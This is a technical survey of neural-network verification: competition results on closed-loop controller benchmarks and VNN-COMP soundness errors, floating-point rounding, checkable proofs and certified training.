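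For CartPole, Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make verification difficult. Every step adds another pass through the network and another simplification of the set, although a shorter control period is not necessarily harder, since the plant moves less in each one. The specification is also unusually strict. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero and must end within 0.001, so the computed set has to become a hundred times narrower in both.

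The spacecraft-docking benchmark is hard to verify even though its plant has linear equations. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target and so forms a curved boundary. The boundary's shape is probably not the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proved the same specification in 7 seconds after halving the range of starting velocities. The full initial set includes states with a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to prevent a proof, even in the first step.

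## Which controllers, time horizons and state dimensions have been verified?

The largest system with a proof in the AINNCS category is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which a network of 192 neurons controls for 50 steps. The longest proof covers 500 steps of a cart balancing a pole, but it holds for only some of the benchmark's initial states. In 2026 the tools settled 21 of the category's 23 instances, the same 21 as in 2024.

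### The 2026 results

The table gives Sasaki and colleagues' results for the 12 benchmarks. "Width" is the difference between a variable's highest and lowest starting values. A tick means verified, a cross falsified and a question mark unknown, and the numbers beside them are times in seconds. A dagger marks a proof that holds only for a smaller initial set. A dash means the competition report gives no number or result.

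| Benchmark | States | Neurons | Steps | Width of initial set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax (continuous control) | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 20 and 1 (positions), 0.2 (speeds) | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 0.1 | ✓ 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | – | 20 | 0.1 | ✓ 9.0 | ✓ 2.9 | – | ✓ 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 60 | 10 | 0.02–0.03 | ✓ 4.7 | ✓ 7.1 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.1 |
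| TORA, tanh | 4 | 60 | 10 | 0.02–0.03 | ✓ 2.4 | ✓ 5.9 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 0.01–0.05 | ✓ 8.0 | ✓ 11 | – | ✓ 7.1 |
| VerticalCAS (8 instances) | 3, plus the last advisory | 9 networks of 100 | 10 | 4 feet of altitude | 3 ✓, 5 ✗, under 0.3 each | 3 ✓, 5 ✗, under 0.4 each | – | 2 ✓, 2 ✗, under 0.1 each |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 20 | 0.175 and 0.2 | ✓ 4.1 | ✓ 0.6 | ✗ 0.03 | ✓ 4.1 |
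| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | – | 20 | 0.3 | ? 5.6 | ✓ 67 | – | ✓ 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | – | 20 | 0.3 | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | – | ✗ 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 20 | 1 in six variables, 0 in six | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | – | ✗ 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 0.01 | ✓ 5.2 | ✓ 3.2 | unclear, 0.9 | ✓ 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 0.8 in six variables, 0 in six | ✓ 33 | ✓ 3,466 | – | ✓† 9.5 |
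| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | 36 (positions), 0.56 (velocities) | ? 95 | – | – | ✓† 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 128 | 30 | 0.2 (positions only) | ✓ 412 | ✓ 135 | – | ? |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 128 | 30 | 0.2 (positions only) | ✓ 2.3 | ✓ 22 | ✓ 33 | ✓ 7.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | – | 500 | 0.2 and 0.1 | ✓† 227 | ? 6.5 | – | – |

Excluding immrax, which analyses a different kind of controller, the tools together verified 14 instances for the full initial set and falsified seven. Spacecraft docking and CartPole remain unresolved. CROWN-Reach verified or falsified 21 instances, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15.

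No controller has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The airplane's controller has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6), but the system violates its specification, so no controller with six outputs has been verified. The quadrotor's controller has three outputs. The largest controller of known size verified for the full initial set is the unicycle's, which has 500 neurons in a single layer.

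These limits come from the problems that participants chose. No benchmark has a larger controller, so the results don't show where the tools would fail. CROWN-Reach's developers say its method for bounding the controller can scale to very large networks, but no closed-loop problem in the category tests this.

The networks are small compared with those in VNN-COMP. The quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers and fewer neurons than an ACAS Xu network, which has 300. But 50 passes through the controller amount to a network with 150 hidden layers and 9,600 neurons, and the tool also has to solve the quadrotor's equations of motion between passes.

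The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Cruise control has six, and the position of the car in front can vary by 20, yet all four tools verified it within four seconds. The specification requires a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed for five seconds after the car in front brakes. At the start, the required distance is at most about 52 and the cars are at least 79 apart, so a tool can overestimate a lot and still complete the proof. Attitude control also has six state variables, but each starts within a range of only 0.01.

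### The quadrotor

The quadrotor's position and velocity along each of three axes can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Its angles and rotation rates all start at zero, so only six of the 12 variables are uncertain at first. The controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there within a five-second horizon. This requirement covers only altitude, so a proof doesn't limit how far the quadrotor drifts sideways.

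CORA verified this in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took about a hundred times as long, splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six ranges was a hundred times narrower, from −0.004 to 0.004. It would take a trillion (100⁶) boxes of that size to cover the full initial set, and checking them one after another at 9.5 seconds each would take about 300,000 years. CROWN-Reach's result shows that tighter bounds make such small boxes unnecessary.

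CROWN-Reach split the set mostly along the three position dimensions. Position does not appear on the right-hand side of any of the quadrotor's equations of motion, so it affects later motion only through the controller. Splitting the positions therefore helps mainly by narrowing the range of inputs to the network, which suggests that the width of that range is part of the difficulty.

CORA's results also suggest that the difficulty here comes more from the network than from the plant. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) explain in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* that CORA could not verify the quadrotor when it approximated every neuron by a linear function, but succeeded after automatically refining some of these approximations.

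### CartPole and spacecraft docking

CartPole is the only benchmark with more than 50 control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and has eight seconds to settle the cart and pole, which must then stay almost exactly in place for two more seconds. CORA proved this for an initial set 40% as wide as the original in each of the four variables, or 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume.

Three such boxes per variable would cover the full range, for a total of 81. If each took as long as the first, the proof would take about five hours. That estimate is probably too low, because CORA's box is the central one, with the states closest to balance. The controller has to make larger corrections from the outer boxes, where CORA's approximations are likely to be worse.

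The specification probably holds for the full set. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the statistical tool GoTube verified it in 40 seconds in 2024, with 90% confidence. GoTube avoids accumulating errors, so its success suggests that error accumulation over 500 steps prevents the other tools from verifying the specification.

Spacecraft docking has only four state variables, but no tool has verified it for the full initial set. CORA's computed reachable set grew explosively over the 40 steps, although simulated runs looked stable. A set that large would violate any useful speed limit, straight or curved, which is further evidence that the limit's curve is not the only obstacle. The controller also has 512 neurons, more than any other single network of known size in the category, and must handle starting positions that vary by 36 in each direction.

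JuliaReach's proof covers only half the range of starting velocities and leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The highest starting speed in that half is about 0.2 below the limit, nearly 30 times the margin in the full set.

GoTube also verified only half the initial set. It starts from a ball of states, and a ball large enough to contain the full set probably includes states that already exceed the speed limit. Its failure on the full set is therefore weak evidence that the specification is false. Nobody has reported a counterexample, and JuliaReach's simulations suggest that the controller is correct.

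### What the falsified results show

One run that violates a specification is enough to falsify it. For the airplane, JuliaReach started from the highest value of each variable and found a violation within seven control steps. CORA searches random simulations for a violation, then computes a guaranteed enclosure of the violating run because ordinary simulations contain numerical errors.

The airplane result proves that the controller violates its specification. Six of the airplane's 12 variables start with a range of 1, but no tool had to follow the whole set of initial states through the control loop, so the result is not evidence that the tools can verify a 12-variable system with such a wide initial set. The quadrotor remains the only 12-variable system proven to meet its specification.

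The airplane's specification also leaves its controller little margin for error. The three angles must not exceed 1, but all three can start at exactly 1. The airplane can also start with a sideways speed of 1, and its sideways position must stay between -1 and 1 for the next two seconds.

In the double-pendulum benchmark, the tools falsified the specification for the controller labelled "more robust" and verified it for the one labelled "less robust". The two controllers face different requirements, so these results don't mean that the labels are wrong. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1 and 1.3. The "less robust" controller must keep all four between −1.7 and 2 for one second, and the "more robust" one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. The upper end of the starting range is therefore only 0.2 below the limit for the "more robust" controller, compared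 with 0.7 for the other. CROWN-Reach's counterexample starts there, with all four variables at 1.3.

Most of the VerticalCAS violations were unavoidable whatever the networks advised. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the controlled aircraft descends towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. They must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Suppose the pilot applies it immediately. After two seconds at an initial descent rate of 28.5, the separation is at most

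133 − 2 × 28.5 + ½ × 10.7 × 2² ≈ 97.5 feet.

No advice could have prevented this violation. At 25.5 feet per second, the same calculation gives 99.5 feet for an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other, so no advice could prevent a violation from part of that initial set either. These two descent rates account for four of the five falsified instances.

The fifth has a descent rate of 22.5 and assumes that the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. The tools verified the specification at the same descent rate when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. The original specification covers every choice the pilot could make, so one bad sequence of choices refutes it for this descent rate.

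At 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the specification under both rules. These results don't cover every possible sequence of choices. Always moving closer is the worst choice at each step, but a different choice could change the network's later advice and lead to a worse outcome overall.

The short time horizon further limits what these results show. The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, but the specification covers only the first ten seconds. A verified instance therefore doesn't cover the moment when the aircraft pass each other, and any violation in a falsified instance occurs at least 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation.

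### How continuous control changes the question

immrax's results are for controllers that act continuously, while the other tools' results are for controllers that hold each action until the next reading. The verdicts agree for cruise control, two TORA controllers and the robust navigation controller. Applying immrax's proofs to the systems the other tools verify would require a bound on how far the two versions can diverge, and its results don't include one.

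The verdicts differ on the single pendulum, whose specification requires the angle to be between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds onward. With continuous control, a run from the upper corner of the initial set enters that range only after 0.5 seconds.

Both verdicts can be right, and the benchmark's history suggests that the margin is small. In 2023 the starting angle could be as high as 1.2, and CORA and JuliaReach falsified the specification even for the controller that holds its actions. The limit is now 1.175, and the specification is true. If such a small change in the starting angle can reverse the verdict, a change in the controller's timing plausibly can too.

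It is unclear whether immrax verified or falsified the attitude control instance. Sasaki and colleagues list it as falsified in their results table but describe it as verified in the text. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) are inconsistent in the same way in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and they write in their discussion that immrax found counterexamples.

### From 2019 to 2026

In 2019, the three tools verified on average fewer than two of the five benchmarks each. By 2022 there were ten benchmarks, three more than the year before, and four tools: CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and POLAR. In *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022) note that developers ran the tools on their own machines, which makes that year's running times hard to compare.

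Since 2023 all tools have run on a shared evaluation system. The number of tools fell to three that year, while the ten benchmarks stayed the same. In 2024 CROWN-Reach and GoTube joined, which raised the number of tools to five, and the organisers added the navigation and CartPole benchmarks, for a total of 12. In 2025 immrax joined and GoTube left, and in 2026 NNV did not return.

NNV's absence hardly affects what the category's remaining tools can prove, because CORA settled all 15 instances that NNV settled in 2025, and did so faster. The number of tools is a poor measure of the field's progress, since several earlier entrants, such as Verisig and POLAR, no longer take part.

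Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 verdicts as essentially unchanged from 2025, and for the four returning tools, every verdict in the results tables is the same. In 2025, the only new proof from a returning tool was CORA's verification of the standard navigation controller. CORA had stopped without a proof after about eight seconds in 2024, but in 2025 it succeeded by repeatedly splitting the initial set for seven minutes. CROWN-Reach had already verified that controller in 2024, so CORA's proof added nothing new to the category as a whole.

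### Better tools and different problems

The verdicts from 2023 and 2024 are harder to compare because the organisers changed three benchmarks in between. They reduced the single pendulum's highest starting angle from 1.2 to 1.175, widened the permitted ranges for both double-pendulum controllers, and doubled the distance that the airplane may drift sideways. The specifications for the single pendulum and the "less robust" double pendulum changed from false to true. Tools that had reported "falsified" for these two in 2023 could therefore report "verified" in 2024 without having improved.

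These changes made the requirements easier for the controllers to meet but made the problems harder for the tools. JuliaReach falsified the old specification for the "less robust" double pendulum in five seconds in 2023, but took 25 minutes to verify the new one in 2024. Both results would count equally in a tally of solved benchmarks.

Results on unchanged problems are better evidence of improvement. In 2022, NNV could verify only one of the three TORA controllers, which took 77 minutes. In 2024 it verified all three, each in under seven minutes. Its developers had changed machines, but a faster machine probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

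Some improvements don't appear in the verdicts. In 2022, JuliaReach could prove the spacecraft docking specification only for positions between 87 and 89 and velocities between −0.01 and 0.01. By 2024 it could do so for positions from 70 to 106 and velocities from −0.14 to 0.14, a set with over 60,000 times the volume, but the full instance counted as unsolved in both years. CORA's initial set for CartPole also seems to have grown. The plot of its 2024 proof spans only a few hundredths in position, too narrow for the set of width 0.08 that CORA has used since 2025.

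The table shows times in seconds on the shared evaluation system for problems that stayed the same:

| Problem and tool | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, CORA | 358 | 215 | 30 | 33 |
| Quadrotor, CROWN-Reach | – | 3,465 | 3,485 | 3,466 |
| TORA (ReLU), CORA | 25 | 15 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| TORA (ReLU), JuliaReach | about 1,500 | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| Unicycle, JuliaReach | 61 | 37 | 16 | 7 |
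| Double pendulum ("less robust"), JuliaReach | – | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |

CORA became about 11 times faster on the quadrotor in three years, and almost all of that gain came by 2025. JuliaReach became more than 20 times faster on TORA while still splitting the initial set into 240 pieces. Most of that speedup came in 2024, when its developers also switched to much simpler polynomials and a looser error tolerance. They had apparently been computing more precisely than the proof required, so better tuning accounts for at least part of the speedup.

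JuliaReach's 2026 gains came instead from new versions of the libraries that handle Taylor models. Its developers rewrote these partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed down the old code, so some of the improvement only recovers lost speed. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach was 2.9 times faster than in 2025 but only 1.8 times faster than in 2024. On attitude control and the robust navigation controller, it was slower than in either year.

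Tuning affects verdicts as well as times. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, point out that participants usually know every specification in advance and can adjust their tools to it, while outside users tend to use the default settings. Another category of the competition, for systems with simpler dynamics, has tried secret benchmarks to prevent this. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed something similar for neural controllers in 2024, but the 2026 results still come from known problems. An engineer with a new controller of similar size would probably get worse results, at least at first.

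The tools may still be improving, even though they have produced no new verdicts since 2024. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 instances in its first year, so it had only docking and CartPole left to settle. Keeping the benchmarks fixed makes times comparable from year to year, but most of the problems are now too easy to show whether the leading tools can handle more than they could two years ago. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, richer plant dynamics and more demanding specifications. The largest state dimension in the benchmarks has been 12 since at least 2022.

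## Can a result reported as verified be trusted?

A "verified" result comes with nothing that others can check, so VNN-COMP's organisers normally discover a false one only when another tool finds a counterexample to the same specification. Anyone can check a "falsified" result by running the counterexample supplied with it through the network.

A result reported as verified can fall short of a real guarantee for three reasons. The verifier may have a bug. Its reasoning may hold only for a network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas computers round almost every result. The program engineers deploy may also differ from the file the verifier analysed.

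### Wrong results in 2025

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found inputs that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. Processors differ in how they order and round calculations, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Wu (2025) told the teams in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers had therefore calculated two sets of results. For the first, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification with zero tolerance when they ran it again, and for the second they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

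Kaulen and colleagues give the number of wrong results in the main track under each rule:

| Tool | Exact check | With tolerance | Where the additional errors arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no wrong results under either rule. SobolBox only samples, so its errors are unsurprising, but CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT use methods that should never prove a false specification.

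On SoundnessBench, the exact check, which the official ranking used, gave full points to 30 wrong verdicts. The benchmark's designers had hidden a counterexample in each of its 50 instances, so every specification was false, but CORA reported 18 of them as verified and NeuralSAT 12. α,β-CROWN also earned full points for falsifying all 50, so opposite answers both counted as correct on at least 18 instances.

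Some of the other errors were less serious, because the error totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, which raise a false alarm instead of hiding a fault. NeuralSAT's five errors under the exact check were probably of this kind. On CIFAR-100, it had 25 accepted counterexamples and four errors, which add up to the 29 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. On TinyImageNet, it had 37 accepted counterexamples and one error, and α,β-CROWN found 38 counterexamples.

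The choice of rule changed the overall ranking only by swapping the tools in fifth and sixth place. One reason is that a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero, so once it has lost all its points, further wrong answers there have no effect.

### NNV on CIFAR-100

NNV's result on CIFAR-100 depended most on whether the check was exact or allowed a tolerance. Under the exact check, NNV came first of five tools, with 190 reported proofs for 200 specifications. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last.

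The 19 were very likely real errors, since α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the specifications and NNV reported 19 of these as verified. NNV gave no answer on the other ten. It reported all the specifications outside these 29 as verified, including 71 that α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor disprove. Nobody has contradicted those 71 results, but there is little reason to trust them, because NNV also reported as verified two thirds of the specifications known to be false.

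NNV's probabilistic method may have produced these verdicts. In the description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, NNV's developers say they choose a method for each benchmark, but they don't say which one they used on CIFAR-100. In 2025, NNV proved nothing on TinyImageNet, whose network is about the same size. This suggests that NNV's ordinary methods could not handle such networks and that it used a different method on CIFAR-100.

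If the 19 results had only a probabilistic guarantee, the errors need not have come from a bug, because such a guarantee allows for exceptions. The mistake would be reporting a statistical result as "verified", which means proved in other tools' results. In 2026 NNV reported 93 proofs on CIFAR-100, and no tool contradicted any of them.

### Benchmarks with known answers

For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed. Two benchmarks avoid this problem.

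*SAT ReLU*, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, is a test based on the theory of why verification is hard. It contains 100 3-SAT logic puzzles, each with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks with one hidden layer. A network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution, and half of the puzzles are solvable.

*SoundnessBench* comes from the α,β-CROWN team and follows an idea that Xingjian Zhou and colleagues published in 2024. Its designers build in counterexamples that the usual gradient-based searches have difficulty finding, so a tool with a faulty proof method will miss them and may report "verified". In 2025 all 50 specifications were false, so a team could have avoided errors by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version has 60 instances and seems to include 14 true specifications, since five tools each proved exactly 14.

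The table shows correct and wrong results. The 2025 figures use the more tolerant rule. A dash means the tool did not take part or has no listed result.

| Tool | SAT ReLU 2025 (of 100) | SAT ReLU 2026 (of 100) | SoundnessBench 2025 (of 50) | SoundnessBench 2026 (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 59 / 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 100 / 0 | – | 53 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 12 | 27 / 8 |
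| CORA | 100 / 0 | 99 / 1 | 0 / 18 | 14 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 59 / 0 | 89 / 0 | – | 21 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 65 / 14 | – | 11 / 0 |
| SobolBox | 10 / 33 | 49 / 0 | – | – |

SoundnessBench, which uses hidden counterexamples, revealed errors that the logic puzzles in SAT ReLU did not. In 2025 CORA and NeuralSAT made 30 mistakes on SoundnessBench and none on SAT ReLU. A year later CORA had no wrong results on SoundnessBench, but NeuralSAT still had eight. α,β-CROWN's only wrong result in the 2026 main track was also on SoundnessBench. The tool's perfect score there in 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because its developers knew how the counterexamples had been hidden.

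Vibecheck had no wrong results in the 2026 main track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Tests with known answers are especially useful for a verifier written largely by AI, because its developers may not know every line of the code, but these tests can only reveal the kinds of errors they cover.

Neither benchmark covers attention. ACT, the tool that reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances in 2026, did not enter SoundnessBench, so those proofs have been neither contradicted nor tested. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many use the same methods and some share code. SuperSimple, for instance, uses the bound-propagation library that α,β-CROWN is built on.

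The organisers do not yet score these benchmarks by their known answers, so a tool loses points for a false proof on SoundnessBench only if another tool finds the hidden counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list scoring by known answers among their ideas for future competitions.

### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

A tolerance on inputs can cause a true specification to be judged false. Suppose a network outputs its input x unchanged, and the specification says that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The specification is true, but if the organisers accept inputs up to a millionth outside that range, x = 1.0000005 counts as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the specification loses 150 points.

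Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly within the specified range. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported "verified" is wrong.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted it receives full points, but tools that reported "verified" lose nothing.
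- Otherwise the counterexample is invalid and its tool loses points.

This protects correct proofs, but two tools can still earn full points for opposite answers, as happened at least once in 2026. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 as verified, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance was reported as both verified and falsified, yet none of the three tools lost any points.

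Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output near a boundary may differ from the exact value that most verifiers analyze. Using the same software version each time makes the decision repeatable but doesn't establish which answer is mathematically right.

The stricter check may also have increased the number of recorded errors. In the 2026 main track, Agate had 955 wrong results, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Most of NeuralSAT's errors were probably invalid counterexamples too. It had 573 accepted counterexamples and 86 errors on safeNLP, a total of 659, which is close to the 662 false specifications there. The error totals are therefore a poor measure of how often the tools claim to have proved a false specification.

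### Proofs about exact numbers and networks that round

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about a real network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a verifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness by Tobler and colleagues. For each image, it compares the winning class's score with every other class's score and certifies the image as robust if each gap is larger than Lε, where ε is the permitted change to the image and L is an upper limit on how fast the gap can change.

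Murray ran three image classifiers in ordinary 32-bit *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, and looked for certified images with a neighbour that the network classified differently. Murray found 30 such images for each classifier before stopping the search. But the values of ε were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than the 0.141 to 0.3 used by Tobler and colleagues. At those larger values, a search among ordinary digital images found no wrong certificates.

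Rounding at 32 bits therefore seems to be a small practical risk for normally trained networks of this kind, but the risk grows as precision falls. With 16-bit arithmetic, which uses less memory and is common in large models, the same search found errors at values of ε up to about 0.009.

Choosing a larger L does not solve the problem, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, and no limit on the rate of change can cover that. Murray instead calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region, and certifies an image only if the gap is large enough to cover this movement as well. The check takes milliseconds per image. Few certificates were lost except on one set of colour photographs, where measurements of the network running at higher precision recovered most of them. ERAN, an older tool that also allows for rounding,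 certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers.

Murray's method covers fully connected networks with activation functions that cause no rounding of their own, such as ReLU. It does not cover the sigmoid, and it would have to be extended to handle the softmax step in transformers.

Rounding also makes the order of a calculation matter, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out. In 32-bit arithmetic,

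16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1, but 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0,

because 16,777,217 has too many digits to store and is rounded down. A verifier that bounds the sum in the first order meets no rounding at all and concludes that the result is exactly 1. A processor that adds in the second order returns 0, which lies outside the verifier's bounds.

Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can vary between runs. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds calculated in the standard ways, even with careful rounding, do not always contain the output of a network deployed this way. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary. They suggest using fixed-point arithmetic instead, because it allows a firm limit on the rounding error.

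### The verified file and the deployed program

Competition tools read a network from a file in a standard format that lists its layers and weights. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that such formats hide most details of the final system, including its number types and numerical optimisations. These details can change a network's properties. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but its 32-bit version sometimes does. A proof that relies on this property would hold for the network described in the file but not for the 32-bit program that runs it.

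Engineers often make larger changes as well, such as storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory or merging several layers into one operation to save time. Each change produces a slightly different function, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it. A specification with a wide margin will probably still hold, but the verdict "verified" does not show how wide the margin was.

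Accidental differences between the verifier's model of a network and the deployed network are usually small. But Szász and colleagues show that someone can deliberately design a network to behave quite differently in a particular deployment than in the verifier's model. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. A buyer who does not trust a network's supplier therefore cannot rely on a proof about the network file alone.

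One remedy is to verify the program's code, including every rounding step. General software verifiers can do this in principle, but they do not scale well to large networks. The verifier in Murray's work has a similar gap. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the experiments used separate Python code that nobody has formally verified.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could output its proof, so that a much simpler program could check it. Users would then have to trust only the checker. The network used earlier to explain verification shows what such a proof contains. Its output is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. The proof has three cases:

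1. If both neurons are on, y = 2x₁. Doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
2. If only the first is on, y = x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
3. If the first is off, the triangle bound gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of −x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The verifier only has to record the cases and the multipliers, such as 2 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and redoes the additions. It doesn't have to search, so it can be short enough for people to inspect or verify formally. Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added this kind of output to Marabou in 2022. NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on generating and checking proofs, as have two of VNN-COMP's organisers, Ladner and Wu.

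The size of such a proof depends mainly on the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives roughly a thousand inequalities. If a proof stored one eight-byte multiplier for each inequality, a single case would take about 8 kilobytes and a million cases about 8 gigabytes. For a network with 100,000 neurons, a million cases would take about 2.4 terabytes. Many multipliers are zero and neighbouring cases have much in common, so a well-designed format could make the proof far smaller. However, the proof must also justify the limits used for each triangle, which adds to its size.

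Checking time grows with the size of the proof, although a checker can process the cases in parallel. Exact fractions would add to the time. In Murray's work, they were too slow for one important step on larger networks, and floating-point arithmetic with a guaranteed error bound was orders of magnitude faster. Some true specifications may have no short proof, and no checker can avoid this difficulty.

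Checkable proofs would expose false results caused by bugs, such as those on SoundnessBench, and would keep statistical results from counting as proofs. They would account for rounding and the deployed program only if the statement being proved described both.

VNN-COMP does not require proofs of "verified" results. Both the 2025 and the 2026 reports describe such proofs as "a longer term goal", and neither sets a date. In the AINNCS category, teams report only a verdict and a running time.

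## What could raise the limits?

Better search and faster hardware, including multiple graphics processors, raise the limits of verification only gradually, because every extra unstable neuron can double the number of cases to check. Changing the problem can help more. Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, replace a long time horizon with a condition on a single step, or divide a system into parts and verify each one. AI systems can also do much of the work of writing verifiers and finding proofs. So far, most successes have been on small systems.

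### Certified training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on individual examples. Certified training also reduces an upper bound on the error over a whole region around each example. MTL-IBP, the method behind the six image classifiers in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, minimises

(1 − w) × L_attack + w × L_bound,

where L_attack is the error on the worst input that a quick search finds in the region, and L_bound is an upper bound on the error calculated with intervals. The true worst error lies between the two. A larger weight w makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

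Some of the lost accuracy comes from loose bounds. In the earlier two-neuron example, the output never exceeds 2, but intervals only show that it never exceeds 4. Training could bring the interval bound down to 2.5 by multiplying the output weights by 0.625, but this would also lower the true maximum to 1.25. The network could then no longer produce outputs between 1.25 and 2, even though they satisfied the specification.

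The navigation benchmark in the AINNCS category tests how robust training affects a controller. A robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal area around the origin after six seconds. The designers trained two controllers, one with ordinary reinforcement learning and one with robust training, which replaces each training state with a set of nearby states and updates the weights using the whole set.

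Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the ordinary one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. CORA may benefit more than the others because its developers also created the training method, which uses sets similar to those in their verifier. But the robust controller was easier to verify with the other two tools as well.

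Large gains are plausible here because errors compound over the 30 control steps. If training reduced the growth of the computed set from 10% to 5% per step, the set would end up 4.3 times its starting width instead of 17 times. However, the benchmark has only one pair of controllers, and Sasaki and colleagues don't compare how well the two perform in normal use, so we don't know how much the training worsens performance in this case, if at all.

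The downside is clearer for image classifiers. The table uses figures from Ladner and colleagues for the six classifiers that Kaulen trained. The last column adds the images on which α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds, so it gives the highest share that could be robust.

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Robust at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
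| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | narrow | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | narrow | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | narrow | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

Good classifiers with standard training get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right but have almost no robustness to changes of 8/255. Networks trained to withstand changes of that size are almost 40 percentage points less accurate, and α,β-CROWN can prove them robust on only about 35% of the images.

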